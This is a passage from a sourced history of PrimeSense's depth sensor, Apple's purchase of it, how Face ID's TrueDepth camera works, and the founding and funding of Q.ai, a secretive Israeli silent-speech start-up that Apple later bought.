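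A cheap depth sensor and free software were useful well outside games. A French robotics centre put the sensor in SAMI, a prototype robot that used it to avoid obstacles. Shopperception studied how shoppers behaved, and Matterport scanned rooms to make three-dimensional floor plans. Robohub's *Apple buys Israel's PrimeSense for $350 million* (2013) also mentions iRobot's Ava, a mobile robot, and a hand-held scanner from 3D Systems. Maizels hoped to put sensors in centres for elderly people to alert carers to falls.

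These uses accounted for few devices, though. The Christian Science Monitor's *Confirmed* reported in November 2013 that PrimeSense's products were in more than 24 million devices. Microsoft had sold 24 million Kinects by February 2013, so nearly all of PrimeSense's sensors must have been in Kinects.

### The break with Microsoft

Microsoft had begun buying other depth-camera technology before Kinect went on sale. In 2009 it acquired the technology of 3DV Systems, another Israeli company. Globes' *3DV fires workers ahead of Microsoft acquisition* reported that the deal valued the company at $34 million. On 29 October 2010, six days before Kinect's launch, Canesta, a Californian maker of depth-sensing chips, announced that it had agreed to a takeover by Microsoft, as Engadget's *Microsoft buys Canesta, continues camera-based domination of our interfaces* (2010) reported.

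According to one story, Microsoft made PrimeSense a generous offer and bought a rival when PrimeSense refused. Shelach repeats the story in *Apple acquisition is a disappointment*, an analysis for Globes, but calls it an "urban legend". It fits the dates only if Microsoft made the offer before late October 2010. Shelach also reports that PrimeSense needed permission from Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, to accept Silver Lake's investment, so Microsoft had some say over PrimeSense's future even if it never tried to buy the company.

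In March 2012 PrimeSense laid off 50 of its 190 employees, cutting jobs in marketing, research and operations, according to Globes' *PrimeSense fires 50 of 190 employees* (2012). In January 2011 Beracha had said that the company had 50 employees and would have 80 the next year. Unless the two figures count staff differently, the 140 employees left after the layoffs were still far more than he had planned.

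Maizels later said that PrimeSense had been changing its product plans to avoid "riding on the fumes of old technology". Microsoft unveiled the new Kinect, for its Xbox One console, only in May 2013. But it had begun planning the console around mid-2011, so PrimeSense may well have known by the time of the layoffs that it was losing its main customer.

The new Kinect had a time-of-flight camera, which sends out light and measures how long it takes to return. Microsoft's *Collaboration, expertise produce enhanced sensing in Xbox One* explains that the timing had to be accurate to a ten-billionth of a second. Light travels 3 centimetres in that time, and it goes to the player and back, so a timing error of that size changes the measured distance by 1.5 centimetres. Microsoft developed the new system partly from Canesta's technology, according to Globes.

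### Capri

PrimeSense was now counting on Capri, a sensor small enough to build into a phone, tablet or laptop. The company announced it in 2012 and showed it at the CES electronics show in Las Vegas in January 2013. Tal Dagan, the vice president of marketing, said it was cheaper than the previous sensor and used less power, and that its software could run on a mobile processor. With Capri in a phone, a parent could photograph a child and learn how much she had grown, or a phone on a car's dashboard could sound an alarm when the driver began to nod off.

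PrimeSense called Capri the world's smallest 3D sensor. It claimed that Capri was ten times smaller than its predecessor, had three times the depth resolution and handled ambient light 50 times better. Handling ambient light mattered most for a phone, because people take phones outdoors, where sunlight drowned out the older sensor's pattern.

The claimed size and resolution are hard to achieve together, because a shorter baseline makes the depth resolution coarser. If "ten times smaller" refers to volume and the sensor kept its proportions, the baseline was a little under half the old one. To triple the resolution as well, PrimeSense would have had to improve the rest of the system more than sixfold, with a sharper camera or finer matching of the pattern. That is possible, but the figures came from PrimeSense, and Engadget reported them without testing them.

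Maizels was still looking for customers in the spring of 2013. He had spent several days in meetings in Silicon Valley when an Engadget reporter met him at San Francisco airport. He said "We're working hard on deals" but would not say whom he had met.

### The sale to Apple

The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported in July 2013 that Apple was in talks to buy PrimeSense. According to Globes, the deal closed on Friday 22 November, the day the Xbox One went on sale. Apple confirmed the purchase two days later, saying that it "buys smaller technology companies from time to time" and declining to discuss its plans.

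Globes' *Apple confirms $350m acquisition of Prime Sense* (2013) reported that the talks had lasted 18 months, so they would have begun in about May 2012, two months after the layoffs. A day earlier, however, the newspaper had written that PrimeSense negotiated with several potential buyers.

Apple never disclosed the price, and PrimeSense would not discuss it, as Associated Press' *Apple acquires Israel's PrimeSense, no terms* (2013) noted. Globes first gave a range of $300 million to $350 million, then settled on $350 million. Most other estimates fell between $345 million and $360 million.

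Globes expected the five founders to receive $50 million to $85 million from the sale to Apple, evidently between them, which would be $10 million to $17 million each if split equally. The Christian Science Monitor took the range to be each founder's share, which can't be right, because five times $85 million is $425 million, more than Apple paid.

Silver Lake owned 20 per cent. If every shareholder received a simple proportion of $350 million, the division looked roughly like this:

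| Recipients | Estimated amount |
|---|---|
| Silver Lake | $70 million |
| The five founders | $50–85 million |
| Earlier investors, Microsoft and employees | $195–230 million |

In 2026, Globes wrote that investors such as Silver Lake took most of the money and that these late investors benefited the most. Investors as a group probably did receive more than half. But Silver Lake's $70 million would have been only 1.4 times the $50 million round it led. Late investors often negotiate the right to be repaid first. If Silver Lake had put in the full $50 million, recovered it and then taken 20 per cent of the rest, it would have received $110 million, still less than a third of the price. The earlier investors and Microsoft had together put in only about $34.5 million. Even if they received no more than half the amount in the table's last row, they would have nearly tripled their money.

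The figures also help to explain why Shelach called the sale a disappointment. If Silver Lake paid $50 million for its 20 per cent, PrimeSense was worth $250 million in early 2011, when Kinect was breaking records and Globes named the company as a candidate for a Nasdaq listing. Almost three years later it sold for only 40 per cent more. Shelach compared it with Nvidia, which had also supplied Microsoft's Xbox and went on to grow as an independent company. In Shelach's judgment, PrimeSense had lost some of its "motivation and capabilities" in its last two years.

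### Staff, customers and OpenNI after the sale

Neither company announced how many of PrimeSense's employees would move to Apple, but Maizels was among them.

PrimeSense's other customers lost a supplier through the sale. Asus became the only remaining source of sensors based on the company's technology. OpenNI's website closed on 23 April 2014, and organisations that relied on the software saved copies of the programs and manuals. They could also keep developing the software because its source code was open. Occipital, an American company that had used PrimeSense's technology in a depth sensor for the iPad, maintained its own version of OpenNI for programmers using that sensor.

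Apple gave no hint of what it wanted the technology for. Globes expected Apple to use it in a television set due in 2015, and perhaps in iPads that would scan shoppers' bodies so they could order clothes in the right size.

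## 2013–2022: From PrimeSense's sensor to Face ID

For almost four years after Apple bought PrimeSense, no Apple product measured depth with a projected pattern. In September 2014 Maizels was still looking forward to the technology reaching an Apple product. "When Apple makes a product, they make a product," he told Weizmann Magazine, adding that this would make PrimeSense's vision bigger than its founders had imagined. In September 2017 Apple announced the iPhone X, which had a depth-sensing camera above the screen and Face ID in place of a fingerprint reader.

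### How a glance unlocks the phone

Face ID uses a group of parts that Apple calls the TrueDepth camera. A flood light illuminates the face evenly with infrared light, a projector casts infrared dots on it, and an infrared camera photographs the face and the dots. Because the phone supplies its own light, Face ID also works in total darkness.

Face ID starts when someone raises the phone or taps the screen, or when an app requires identification. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the phone detects a face, then checks that the eyes are open and looking at the device. This makes it harder to unlock a phone by holding it in front of its sleeping owner. The check is off when VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader for blind people, is running, and other users can turn it off.

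Next the projector casts its dots. Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017), published the month the iPhone X went on sale, puts the number at "over 30,000", while the current guide says only "thousands". The phone calculates a depth map from the dots and also takes a flat infrared picture. The depth map records the shape of the nose and eye sockets, and the infrared picture adds features with little relief, such as eyebrows.

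The phone takes several depth maps and flat pictures in a random order and projects a pattern specific to that device. An attacker using recorded images would have to reproduce both the order and the pattern. The phone also signs the images digitally and sends them to the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of its main chip whose data other software cannot read. The signature lets the Secure Enclave detect any images altered or replaced on the way.

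A neural network, a program that has learned from examples, runs inside the Secure Enclave and turns the images into what Apple calls a "mathematical representation" of the face. Apple hasn't published the network's design. Face recognition programs generally turn each picture into a list of numbers, and training makes these lists similar for pictures of the same person and dissimilar for pictures of different people. In a simple version, the program adds up the squared differences between two lists and accepts the face if the total is below a threshold. A lower threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the owner more often.

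The phone compares the new representation with those it stored during Face ID setup, when the owner turned their head to show several angles. It then discards the images. The stored data never leaves the phone, and apps that use Face ID receive only a result showing whether the face matched.

According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, the company trained its networks on more than a billion images, including infrared and depth images from studies whose participants had given informed consent. A separate network checks for photographs and masks. A photograph is easier to detect because it is flat, whereas the tip of a real nose is a couple of centimetres nearer the camera than the cheeks. A good mask has the right shape, so the depth map alone can't expose it, and Apple doesn't disclose which other signs the network uses. In November 2017 Bkav, a Vietnamese security company, demonstrated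 a mask that unlocked an iPhone X, although making it required a detailed scan of the owner's face.

A match has to unlock the phone's encrypted files as well as its screen. According to the 2017 paper, a phone without Face ID discards the keys to its most protected files whenever it locks, and the owner must enter the passcode to get the files back. With Face ID on, the phone keeps those keys but encrypts them with a second key, which it gives to the Face ID part of the Secure Enclave. A matching face releases the second key. Restarting the phone destroys that key, so the owner must always enter the passcode afterward.

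Face ID updates its stored data as the user's face changes. After a successful match, it may keep the new representation for a limited number of later matches. If a face narrowly fails to match and the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone takes another capture and adds it to the stored data. This helps when the owner grows a beard, but a brother who looks like the owner and knows the passcode could also get his own face added this way.

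### How often Face ID accepts the wrong person

According to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID is less than 1 in 1 million, about the same as the chance of guessing a random six-digit passcode on the first try. For Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader, the chance is less than 1 in 50,000 with one finger enrolled.

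An owner can also enrol a second appearance. A stranger could then match either stored face, which doubles the risk of a false match to as much as 1 in 500,000. After five failed attempts, the phone requires the passcode.

The figure doesn't hold for twins, siblings who look like the owner, or children under 13, whose distinctive features may not have fully developed. Apple called the probability in these cases "different" in its 2017 paper and calls it "higher" in its current guide. The probability rises further when the owner has turned on the option to unlock the phone while wearing a face mask, available on the iPhone 12 and later models. Apple does not say how much higher it is in any of these cases, but advises anyone worried to use a passcode.

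Apple calculated all these figures itself and does not describe the tests behind them. Its guides also omit the rate of the opposite error, in which Face ID rejects the phone's owner. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell how much convenience Apple gave up to reach 1 in a million.

### The TrueDepth camera beside PrimeSense's sensor

The TrueDepth camera works on the same principle as the sensor PrimeSense supplied for Kinect. Both project a pattern with a similar number of dots and use a single infrared camera to calculate distance from the pattern's shift.

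| | Kinect sensor | TrueDepth camera |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | 34,749 | Over 30,000 |
| Working distance | 0.8–3.5 m | 25–50 cm works best |
| Gap between projector and camera | 75 mm | Less than about 35 mm |
| Light source for the dots | One laser diode, actively cooled | Array of tiny lasers on a chip |
| Use | Continuous, 30 depth maps a second | Short bursts for Face ID |

The working distance accounts for much of the difference in detail. Kinect, which only had to find a head, puts only about 300 dots on a face 15 centimetres wide and 20 high at a distance of 2 metres. At 40 centimetres, the same field of view covers 1/25 of the area. If the TrueDepth camera spreads its dots over a similar field, about 6,000 land on the face, which is enough to record the shape of a nose.

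Size was a harder problem, because the iPhone X is 71 millimetres wide, narrower than the gap between Kinect's projector and camera. Apple put both parts in a notch about half the width of the phone. Placing them closer together makes depth measurements coarser, but working at a shorter distance makes them finer. If the gap were 25 millimetres, a third of Kinect's, and everything else stayed the same, the smallest step in depth would be 1.4 millimetres at 40 centimetres, compared with Kinect's 11 millimetres at 2 metres.

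Apple also needed a different light source. A diffractive plate like Kinect's sends each dot out at an angle that depends on the laser's wavelength. An ordinary laser diode's wavelength typically drifts by about 0.3 nanometres per degree of warming, so ten degrees would move dots at the edge of Kinect's picture by more than a pixel. PrimeSense prevented this with active cooling, but a phone has little room or power for that. Apple used vertical-cavity surface-emitting lasers, or VCSELs, which shine straight up from the surface of a chip and drift only about a quarter as much.

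Power matters more in a phone than in a box beside a television. Asus's Xtion Pro, which used PrimeSense's technology, ran from a USB port that supplied up to 2.5 watts. At 2.5 watts, a sensor left running would empty the iPhone X's battery in about four hours. Face ID uses the projector only briefly, when someone wakes the phone or an app needs to check the user's face. The short range also reduces the power needed. The same amount of light spread over an area 25 times smaller makes the dots 25 times brighter, so a weaker projector can still produce dots that stand out in sunlight.

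Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives the best distance for Face ID as 25 to 50 centimetres and describes the laser's output as too low to harm eyes or skin. The phone may switch the laser system off if the hardware is damaged, because a faulty repair could expose someone to hazardous light.

When Apple bought PrimeSense, the company was already developing Capri, a smaller version of its sensor meant to fit in a phone. No published document shows how much of Capri remains in the TrueDepth camera.

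### How much of Face ID came from PrimeSense

Many accounts overstate PrimeSense's role in Face ID. ISRAEL21c, an Israeli news site, writes that PrimeSense developed Face ID and "was later sold to Apple", but Apple bought the company in 2013, four years before Face ID came out. Bloomberg says Apple acquired the startup "to develop Face ID". That may have been Apple's plan, but the company declined to discuss its purpose in 2013, and nothing published since shows that it had Face ID in mind. Globes credits the purchase with enabling Apple's facial recognition algorithm, but the algorithm is the part of Face ID least connected to PrimeSense, whose sensor measured shapes and did not identify people.

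Apple's Vision Pro headset also shows that a depth camera and a method of recognising people are separate inventions. It has a TrueDepth system, according to TechInsights' *Apple Vision Pro*, but recognises its wearer by the iris.

The narrower claim, that Face ID's way of measuring depth descends from PrimeSense's, has much better support, some of it from patents. Apple took over the invention that Zalevsky and colleagues first filed in 2005 and kept extending it through continuations, which are new applications that keep the original description but claim different aspects of it. Apple filed one on 4 September 2016, a year before it announced the iPhone X. The application's summary describes the same method, using a "non-periodic pattern" and a diffractive element, and its description lists "cameras in cellular devices" among the possible uses. A continuation can't add new material to the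 description, so the inventors must already have been thinking of phones in 2006.

Apple's *Multi-Modal Depth Mapping* (2020) continues another family of applications, which began in July 2009, when PrimeSense was still independent. It describes the same matching against a reference picture and adds a second way to estimate depth where the pattern is hard to read, such as on brightly lit or dark surfaces. The program can compare the infrared picture with one from a colour camera and use the difference between the two views.

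Patent continuations show that Apple thought the inventions worth protecting, possibly as much to block rivals as to cover its own products, but they don't prove that the iPhone uses those inventions. New inventions by PrimeSense's engineers after the sale are better evidence that Apple was developing the technology. Fox Business' *Apple Likely Dreamed Up 3D Sensing Five Years Ago* cites a patent on a structured-light projector that PrimeSense engineers in Israel filed in June 2014, seven months after Apple bought the company. Apple received the patent in July 2016.

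Some of those engineers stayed for years. Alexander Shpunt, who designed the original sensor, became a Distinguished Engineer at Apple and worked on perception systems for several products, according to CTech, Calcalist's English-language site. Yuval Gerson, another PrimeSense veteran, designed systems that use microscopic moving parts on chips. In 2021 the two founded Lyte, a robotics company, with Arman Hajati, an Apple engineer who had not come from PrimeSense. *Former Apple engineers launch 'visual brain' to help robots see* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Star, credits all three with a major role in the depth sensing behind Face ID and calls PrimeSense its "genesis". The article marked Lyte's public launch, when the founders had reason to stress their past success, but it credits them only for depth sensing, not for all of Face ID.

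The most useful account of who did the work, and one of the earliest, is a 2017 report by Ynetnews, an Israeli news site. It traced the technology directly to PrimeSense and said that Apple's Israeli teams had supplied many of the original ideas and helped develop essential parts of the sensors, cameras and face recognition. But it said that American teams at Apple's headquarters did most of the development. Part of the report relies on an unnamed source familiar with Apple, who praised the Israeli laboratory. An Israeli outlet with such a source had little reason to play down Israel's share, which makes its statement about the American teams more believable.

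Ynetnews dates Apple's work on face recognition to the previous 18 months, so it would have begun around the spring of 2016, more than two years after Apple bought PrimeSense. The projector patent of 2014 shows that work on the hardware began earlier. iPhone in Canada's *Apple SVP Talks iPhone Chipmaking, Face ID Security, AR and More* also reports that Johny Srouji, Apple's head of hardware technologies, said his team planned its processors three years ahead. The 18 months may therefore cover only the recognition software or the final push towards a product.

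### Who else built it

Srouji's team designed the A11 Bionic, the iPhone X's main chip. The chip included a neural engine, built to run neural networks quickly, and part of that engine did the face matching inside the Secure Enclave. The phone needed this to compare its depth map with the owner's face quickly and privately.

Outside suppliers made important parts. STMicroelectronics, a European chip company, makes the infrared image sensor, according to TechInsights' *iPhone 17’s TrueDepth Camera* (2026). The sensor changed little from 2017 until STMicroelectronics redesigned it for the iPhone 17 Pro Max. In December 2017 Apple committed $390 million to Finisar, an American maker of VCSELs, to expand production. iFixit guessed in its *iPhone X Teardown* that Apple had spent hundreds of millions of dollars after 2013 on bringing PrimeSense's technology to market. iFixit had no accounts to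 support this, but the commitment to Finisar alone exceeded the estimated price of PrimeSense.

Apple bought other Israeli companies whose work may have contributed to Face ID. In 2015 it acquired LinX, a maker of small cameras for phones, for around $20 million. In early 2017 it acquired RealFace, which made face recognition software. MacRumors' *Apple Acquires Israeli Firm RealFace Specializing in Facial Recognition* (2017) described the purchase as too late to affect that year's iPhone, and Ynetnews later reported that Apple had not yet integrated the software. In July 2026, however, CTech wrote that RealFace's technology had gone into Face ID. These reports are consistent if Apple added the technology after the first version.

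The CTech article is about Hemispheric, a company that uses AI to interpret brain activity, and its co-founder Gidi Littwin, who had also co-founded RealFace. It calls Littwin "one of the co-inventors of Face ID". The Israeli news site Walla went further in its headline *האיש שמאחורי ה-Face ID באפל משיק מודל AI פורץ דרך לפענוח המוח* (2026), which translates as "The man behind Face ID at Apple launches a groundbreaking AI model for decoding the brain".

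Patents partly support Littwin's claim. Patent Leaderboard's *Gideon Littwin* lists him as an inventor on Apple patents titled "Biometric authentication techniques", one of them granted in January 2024. But that patent has 24 inventors, including Deepti Prakash, Lucia Ballard and Jerrold Hauck, which supports CTech's description of him as "one of the co-inventors" rather than Walla's "the man".

The headlines about PrimeSense's founders have the same fault. Becker's Hospital Review's *Inventors behind Apple Face ID test new brain-computer interface tool at Mayo* calls Maizels, Shpunt and Michael Shpigelmacher "the group behind Apple's face identification technology". That claim is strong for Shpunt, at least for depth sensing. For the other two, the article's only evidence is that they sold PrimeSense to Apple and that PrimeSense provided the technology. Such descriptions tend to appear when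 someone launches or promotes a new company, and a product that millions of people use every day is a better introduction than being one of two dozen inventors on a patent.

### Maizels at Apple

No published account gives Maizels's job title or team at Apple, or names any product he worked on there. The 2014 Weizmann profile quotes him on Apple's reputation for finishing what it starts but does not describe his work there. The article about Lyte describes the PrimeSense engineers behind Face ID's depth sensing but does not mention him.

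His patents are the most detailed record, and they contain little about those years. Patent Leaderboard's *Aviad Maizels* lists nine that belong to Apple, granted between 2015 and 2020. Five of them continue the 2005 invention. The other four cover ways of controlling devices and projecting images into a room:

| Patent | Granted |
|---|---|
| Interactive reality augmentation for natural interaction | 2015 |
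| Adaptive projector | 2015 |
| Adaptive projector for projecting content into a three-dimensional virtual space | 2017 |
| Enhanced 3D interfacing for remote devices | 2020 |

Shpunt co-invented all nine patents, and Tamir Berliner, another PrimeSense founder, co-invented three. The patents cover subjects PrimeSense worked on before the sale. Their grant dates are not evidence that Maizels invented anything at Apple, because an owner can keep filing continuations of old inventions without new work by the inventors. None of the nine titles concerns face recognition, and Maizels is not an inventor on Littwin's biometric patents. Maizels's own patents on identifying people came later, at Q.ai.

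This leaves his part in Face ID uncertain. He is a named inventor of the method that Face ID's depth sensing derives from, and he helped build the company that made the method cheap enough for a mass-market product. He may also have led people or shaped plans at Apple, work that seldom results in a patent. But nobody has published evidence that he designed any part of Face ID.

The date of his departure is equally unclear. Calcalist reports that he left shortly before founding Q.ai, which suggests he left in 2021 or 2022, after about eight years. According to ISRAEL21c, he had already co-founded Bionaut Labs in 2017 with Shpigelmacher and Shpunt to develop tiny robots that doctors could steer through the brain to deliver drugs or perform surgery. The founders first invested their own money and later raised more than $63 million.

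Bionaut's *Team* page lists Maizels as executive chairman. That position need not be full-time, so he could have held it while working for Apple, but he could also have left Apple years before Q.ai. Neither he nor Apple has published the date he left.

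## 2022–2025: Q.ai is founded, financed and kept secret

Maizels helped to start at least two other companies before Q.ai. The first was Bionaut Labs, which makes medical robots less than a millimetre long, with moving parts that an operator controls with magnets from outside the body. ISRAEL21c dates its founding to 2017, but a launch statement from Bionaut Labs (2021) gives 2016, which is probably right because it comes from the company. Bionaut worked out of public view until March 2021, when it announced $20 million of funding led by Khosla Ventures, a Californian venture capital firm. By then it had steered a robot through the brain of a large animal and used others to treat human tumours growing in mice. A later round added $43.2 million, according to CTech.

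The launch statement is weak evidence that Maizels had left Apple by March 2021, at least nine months before he founded Q.ai. It describes him as Bionaut's executive chairman and as the former founder and chief executive of PrimeSense, but mentions no job at Apple. However, someone with a second job may prefer to leave his employer out of a press release. The statement is also imprecise about his past, since Inon Beracha was PrimeSense's chief executive from at least 2006.

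The second company, NewMoo, makes milk protein without cows. Maizels is its chairman and one of four co-founders, according to Cultivated X, a news site about animal-free food. NewMoo alters plants so their seeds contain caseins, which make up about 80 per cent of the protein in milk and help cheese to melt and stretch. Farmers can grow the plants in ordinary fields, and NewMoo turns the harvest into a liquid for cheesemakers. The method comes from research at the Weizmann Institute, where Maizels took his master's degree and later joined the international board. AgriTechTomorrow's *NewMoo Creates Casein in Plants for Crafting Moo-Free Cheese* (2024) dates the company to 2021 and reports that it raised $7 million. Maizels was still its chairman when it announced its work in 2024, two years after he became chief executive of Q.ai.

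### Yonatan Wexler and Avi Barliya

Yonatan Wexler, Q.ai's chief technology officer, specialises in computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images. He did research at the University of Maryland, Oxford, the Weizmann Institute and Microsoft, according to the University of Haifa's *Yonatan Wexler*. In 2003 he shared the Marr Prize, the best-paper award of the International Conference on Computer Vision, with Andrew Fitzgibbon and Andrew Zisserman. Their program used photographs of a scene to calculate how it would look from a new position. The photographs often left several possible colours for a point in the new picture, so the program chose colours that made each small patch resemble a patch in one of the originals. Fitzgibbon later worked at Microsoft on the software that tracked Kinect players' bodies.

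Wexler then led research and development at OrCam, a Jerusalem company started by the founders of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. OrCam's main product is a camera that clips onto glasses. It reads text aloud to blind and visually impaired people, identifies supermarket products and recognises faces, according to The Jerusalem Post. The second version was the size of a finger. OrCam also made a hand-held reader for people with dyslexia or mild sight loss, which Time magazine named one of its best inventions in 2021, according to NoCamels (2021), an Israeli technology news site.

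His later work at OrCam came closer to Q.ai's. Patent Leaderboard's *Yonatan Wexler* lists 13 OrCam patents granted to him in 2022, including "Lip-tracking hearing aid" and "Selective amplification of speaker of interest". The titles show that Wexler was already combining lip movements with sound in wearable devices, though not how the inventions work. Q.ai's idea of using a camera to help with speech is at least as likely to have come from OrCam as from PrimeSense, Maizels's earlier company, to which press accounts usually trace Q.ai.

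Calcalist calls Avi Barliya, the chief operating officer, an artificial intelligence researcher. According to GV, he has started several companies and has worked on self-driving technology and on a spacecraft for SpaceIL, the Israeli non-profit whose Beresheet probe crashed while trying to land on the Moon in April 2019. GV does not name his self-driving company or explain what he did on the spacecraft.

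### The first investors

Eden Shochat of Aleph knew Maizels because TheMarker, an Israeli business newspaper, had put them both on its "40 under 40" list and photographed the group together. They became friends, but Maizels did not ask him to invest in Q.ai. When Shochat eventually called, Maizels said the company was "most likely not going to work" and he hadn't wanted to let Shochat down.

Aleph had found the company without his help. Shochat (2026), in *No Fucking Way*, a post published the day Apple confirmed the purchase, writes only that three colleagues "picked up a signal" that Maizels, Wexler and Barliya were shareholders in a new company. According to Globes, the colleagues saw this in Israel's company registry, a public record that lists shareholders.

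The founders showed Shochat a prototype they had built themselves, which he remembers as "Messy. Early." He asked Liran Tam, an engineer experienced in signal processing and machine learning, whether the design could work, but doesn't say what Tam thought. He also asked Yaniv Taigman, with whom he had founded the face-recognition company face.com, about Wexler. "He's the real deal," Taigman replied. Aleph presumably heard enough to go ahead.

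Shochat advised Maizels to avoid "financing risk", the danger that a company will run out of money before its research succeeds. Aleph looked for a co-investor, and Maizels chose GV from three candidates. In 2022 the two firms led Q.ai's seed round, which is usually a start-up's first substantial investment from professional investors.

The Series A, normally a larger round than the one before it, followed in 2023 to fund further development. Shochat credits Mamoon Hamid of Kleiner Perkins and Nabeel Hyatt of Spark Capital with leading it together, but Hamid writes that Kleiner Perkins led it and thanks Hyatt only as a collaborator. GV invested again.

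### How much Q.ai raised

Published figures for Q.ai's funding range from $24.5 million to about $100 million. The lower figures come from business databases, including PitchBook, which Globes cited the day after the sale, and that of Startup Nation Central, a non-profit that tracks Israeli technology companies. Startup Nation Central's entry, *Q (CUE)* (2024), lists a single funding round and eight investors.

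| Account | Amount raised | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Startup Nation Central | $24.5 million | One seed round, June 2022 |
| Calcalist | $24.5 million | January 2023 |
| Globes, citing PitchBook | $25 million | One round, 2023 |
| GV | Not stated | Seed in 2022, Series A in 2023 |
| Globes, four days after the sale | About $100 million | Seed and Series A |

The first three rows probably describe the same money. According to PitchBook, the investors bought 45.8 per cent of the shares at a valuation of $53.4 million. Dividing $24.5 million by $53.4 million gives 45.9 per cent, while $25 million would give 46.8, so PitchBook's $25 million looks like $24.5 million rounded up. The valuation must also include the new money, which means the investors valued Q.ai at $28.9 million before their investment.

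Q.ai almost certainly raised two rounds. GV, Shochat and Hamid all mention a Series A, and though the investors had good reason to praise Q.ai on the day of its sale, they had little reason to invent a second round. The database's date of June 2022 can't be right for the full $24.5 million, because its list of investors includes Kleiner Perkins, which joined in 2023. The $24.5 million is either the Series A alone or the total of the two rounds.

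Outside investors probably owned more than 45.8 per cent of Q.ai by the end of 2023. If the $24.5 million was the Series A alone, the seed investors' shares add to that figure. If it covered both rounds, the seed investors probably paid less per share, so their money bought more of the company than the calculation assumes. The estimate depends on PitchBook's valuation, which no investor has confirmed.

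The estimate of $100 million is harder to check. CTech's *Why Apple paid billions for a company with no revenue* gives the same figure, but both outlets attribute it only to "estimates" and may have heard it from the same person. It also conflicts with PitchBook's valuation. A company worth $53.4 million, including new investment, can't have raised $100 million by then unless it had already spent much of it. So either the valuation is wrong or Q.ai raised most of the money later, in an unannounced round. The lists of investors provide slight evidence of a later round. CTech includes Gradient Ventures, Google's fund for AI companies, and Globes includes Samsung Next, Samsung's venture arm. Neither is among the eight investors in the database, which Startup Nation Central last updated in February 2025, though it may have missed them.

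Reports also differ on the number of employees. CTech and Ynetnews put it at about 100 at the time of the sale. Globes wrote "over 100" in *Apple buys Israeli startup Q.ai* (2026) and 270 the next day. The database's figure of 263, from a year before the sale, supports the higher number.

If each employee cost $150,000 a year in pay, office space and equipment, and the staff grew steadily from zero over three and a half years, Q.ai would have spent about $26 million to reach 100 employees or about $71 million to reach 270. PitchBook's figure of $24.5 million therefore roughly fits a staff of 100, but it could not have paid for 270. If Globes and the database are right about the staff, Q.ai must have raised much more, and $100 million becomes plausible.

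### What outsiders could find out

Q.ai never formally announced that it existed and did not recruit publicly, according to CTech. Many investors in the industry had not heard of it. Shochat writes that Q.ai was the first company in Aleph's portfolio to be sold before Aleph had announced its investment. After the sale, he still did not disclose what the company had built, writing, "Apple's not letting me say yet."

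Q.ai's website promised "a new kind of quiet" in a noisy world, according to Ynetnews' *The silent breakthrough*. The company's LinkedIn page read, "Biology can only take us so far. Q.ai will do the rest." The page also mentioned privacy, accessibility, many languages and "extremely high bandwidth", meaning a fast flow of information between person and machine.

By early 2025, however, Startup Nation Central's public database listed the company's three founders, their positions, eight investors and a street address in Ramat Gan, next to Tel Aviv. The entry described the product only as "communication enhancement technology", wording similar to that on the LinkedIn page. The company's patent applications, filed under the name Q (Cue) Ltd., revealed far more once they were published, which normally happens 18 months after the first filing.

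Maizels had worked in secret before. PrimeSense displayed its early website in mirror image, and Bionaut operated in secret for more than four years and NewMoo for three. Secrecy gave Q.ai time to develop its technology before larger companies could copy it, but also meant that no outsider tested it. The investors based their praise on demonstrations that the public has never seen.

### The war

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, and the Israeli army called up hundreds of thousands of reservists. About 30 per cent of Q.ai's employees had to leave for military service, according to GV. For months afterwards, rocket alarms interrupted Q.ai's weekly meetings with its investors, and the staff ran to bomb shelters.

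Calcalist reported the same percentage, but took it from a LinkedIn post by GV's Tom Hulme, so only one source supports it. Nobody has published the number of employees at the time, but at a company of 60, it would have been 18 people.

Hulme wrote that the team never complained and kept making "technical breakthroughs". GV's post says the war slowed the company less than its writer could have imagined, but it doesn't say how long the delay was or which work suffered.

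### The attempt to raise $200 million

Globes wrote that Q.ai's founders sold it in the middle of development, with no sales and no real product on the market. Startup Nation Central still listed the company as being at the research and development stage in February 2025. Wexler's summary of its history, quoted by Hamid, was "3.5 years to develop a scifi concept into a product", which is a generous description of how far the company had got.

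According to Globes, which gives no date, the founders tried to raise $200 million before the sale, but investors turned them down because the sum was so large for a company without sales. At the same assumed $150,000 a year each, the money would have covered the pay and other costs of 270 employees for about five years. It would have covered 100 employees for about 13 years, so a company of that size would probably have wanted it for something more expensive than staff, such as manufacturing.

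Globes reports that the founders then hired an investment house to look for a buyer, and that it soon found Apple. CTech partly supports this account, writing in January 2026 that Q.ai had "recently explored raising additional capital" before Apple bought it, but it did not mention the amount or any rejections.

Shochat, who sat on Q.ai's board, doesn't mention the fundraising. He says the founders gave up their independence because Apple could put their technology into devices that billions of people use. Globes names no source for the failed round, but Shochat was celebrating the sale and had an obvious reason to leave out a failed round. Both accounts may be true, since founders who can't raise enough money to launch a product themselves have more reason to want Apple's customers. If Globes is right, Q.ai ran into the financing risk that Shochat had warned Maizels about in 2022.

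## How Q.ai's patents turn movements of the cheek into words

Q.ai never released a product, and its patents are the fullest public account of its technology. They describe inventions that the company may not have built. An American applicant must explain an invention well enough for a skilled engineer to make it, but does not normally have to demonstrate a working example. Applicants also describe as many variations as they can, so that competitors can't easily get around the patent. Q.ai's patents cover an ear clip, glasses, an earbud and a phone, and outsiders can't tell which of these, if any, the company meant to sell.

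Reporters who covered Q.ai's sale to Apple had little information besides its patents. UploadVR's *Apple Acquired "Silent Speech" Startup Q.ai*, for example, infers what the technology is from the founders' careers and one patent filing.

### When Q.ai filed

Some of those reports made the idea look newer than it was. According to Biometric Update's *Apple acquires facial expression detection specialist, co-founder linked to Face ID*, Q.ai "filed a patent in 2025" on facial skin micromovements. Reuters, in a passage quoted by the Apple analyst Neil Cybart, also dated the application to 2025. Q.ai did apply for patents that year, but the filing history in one of its American patents, *Facial movements wake up wearable* (2024), goes back to August 2021.

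| Date | Filing or grant |
|---|---|
| 4 August 2021 | Provisional American application |
| 16 May 2022 | International application on the sensing device |
| 12 July 2022 | International application on decoding the signals |
| 20 February 2024 | First American patent |
| 13 May 2026 | European patent on the sensing device |

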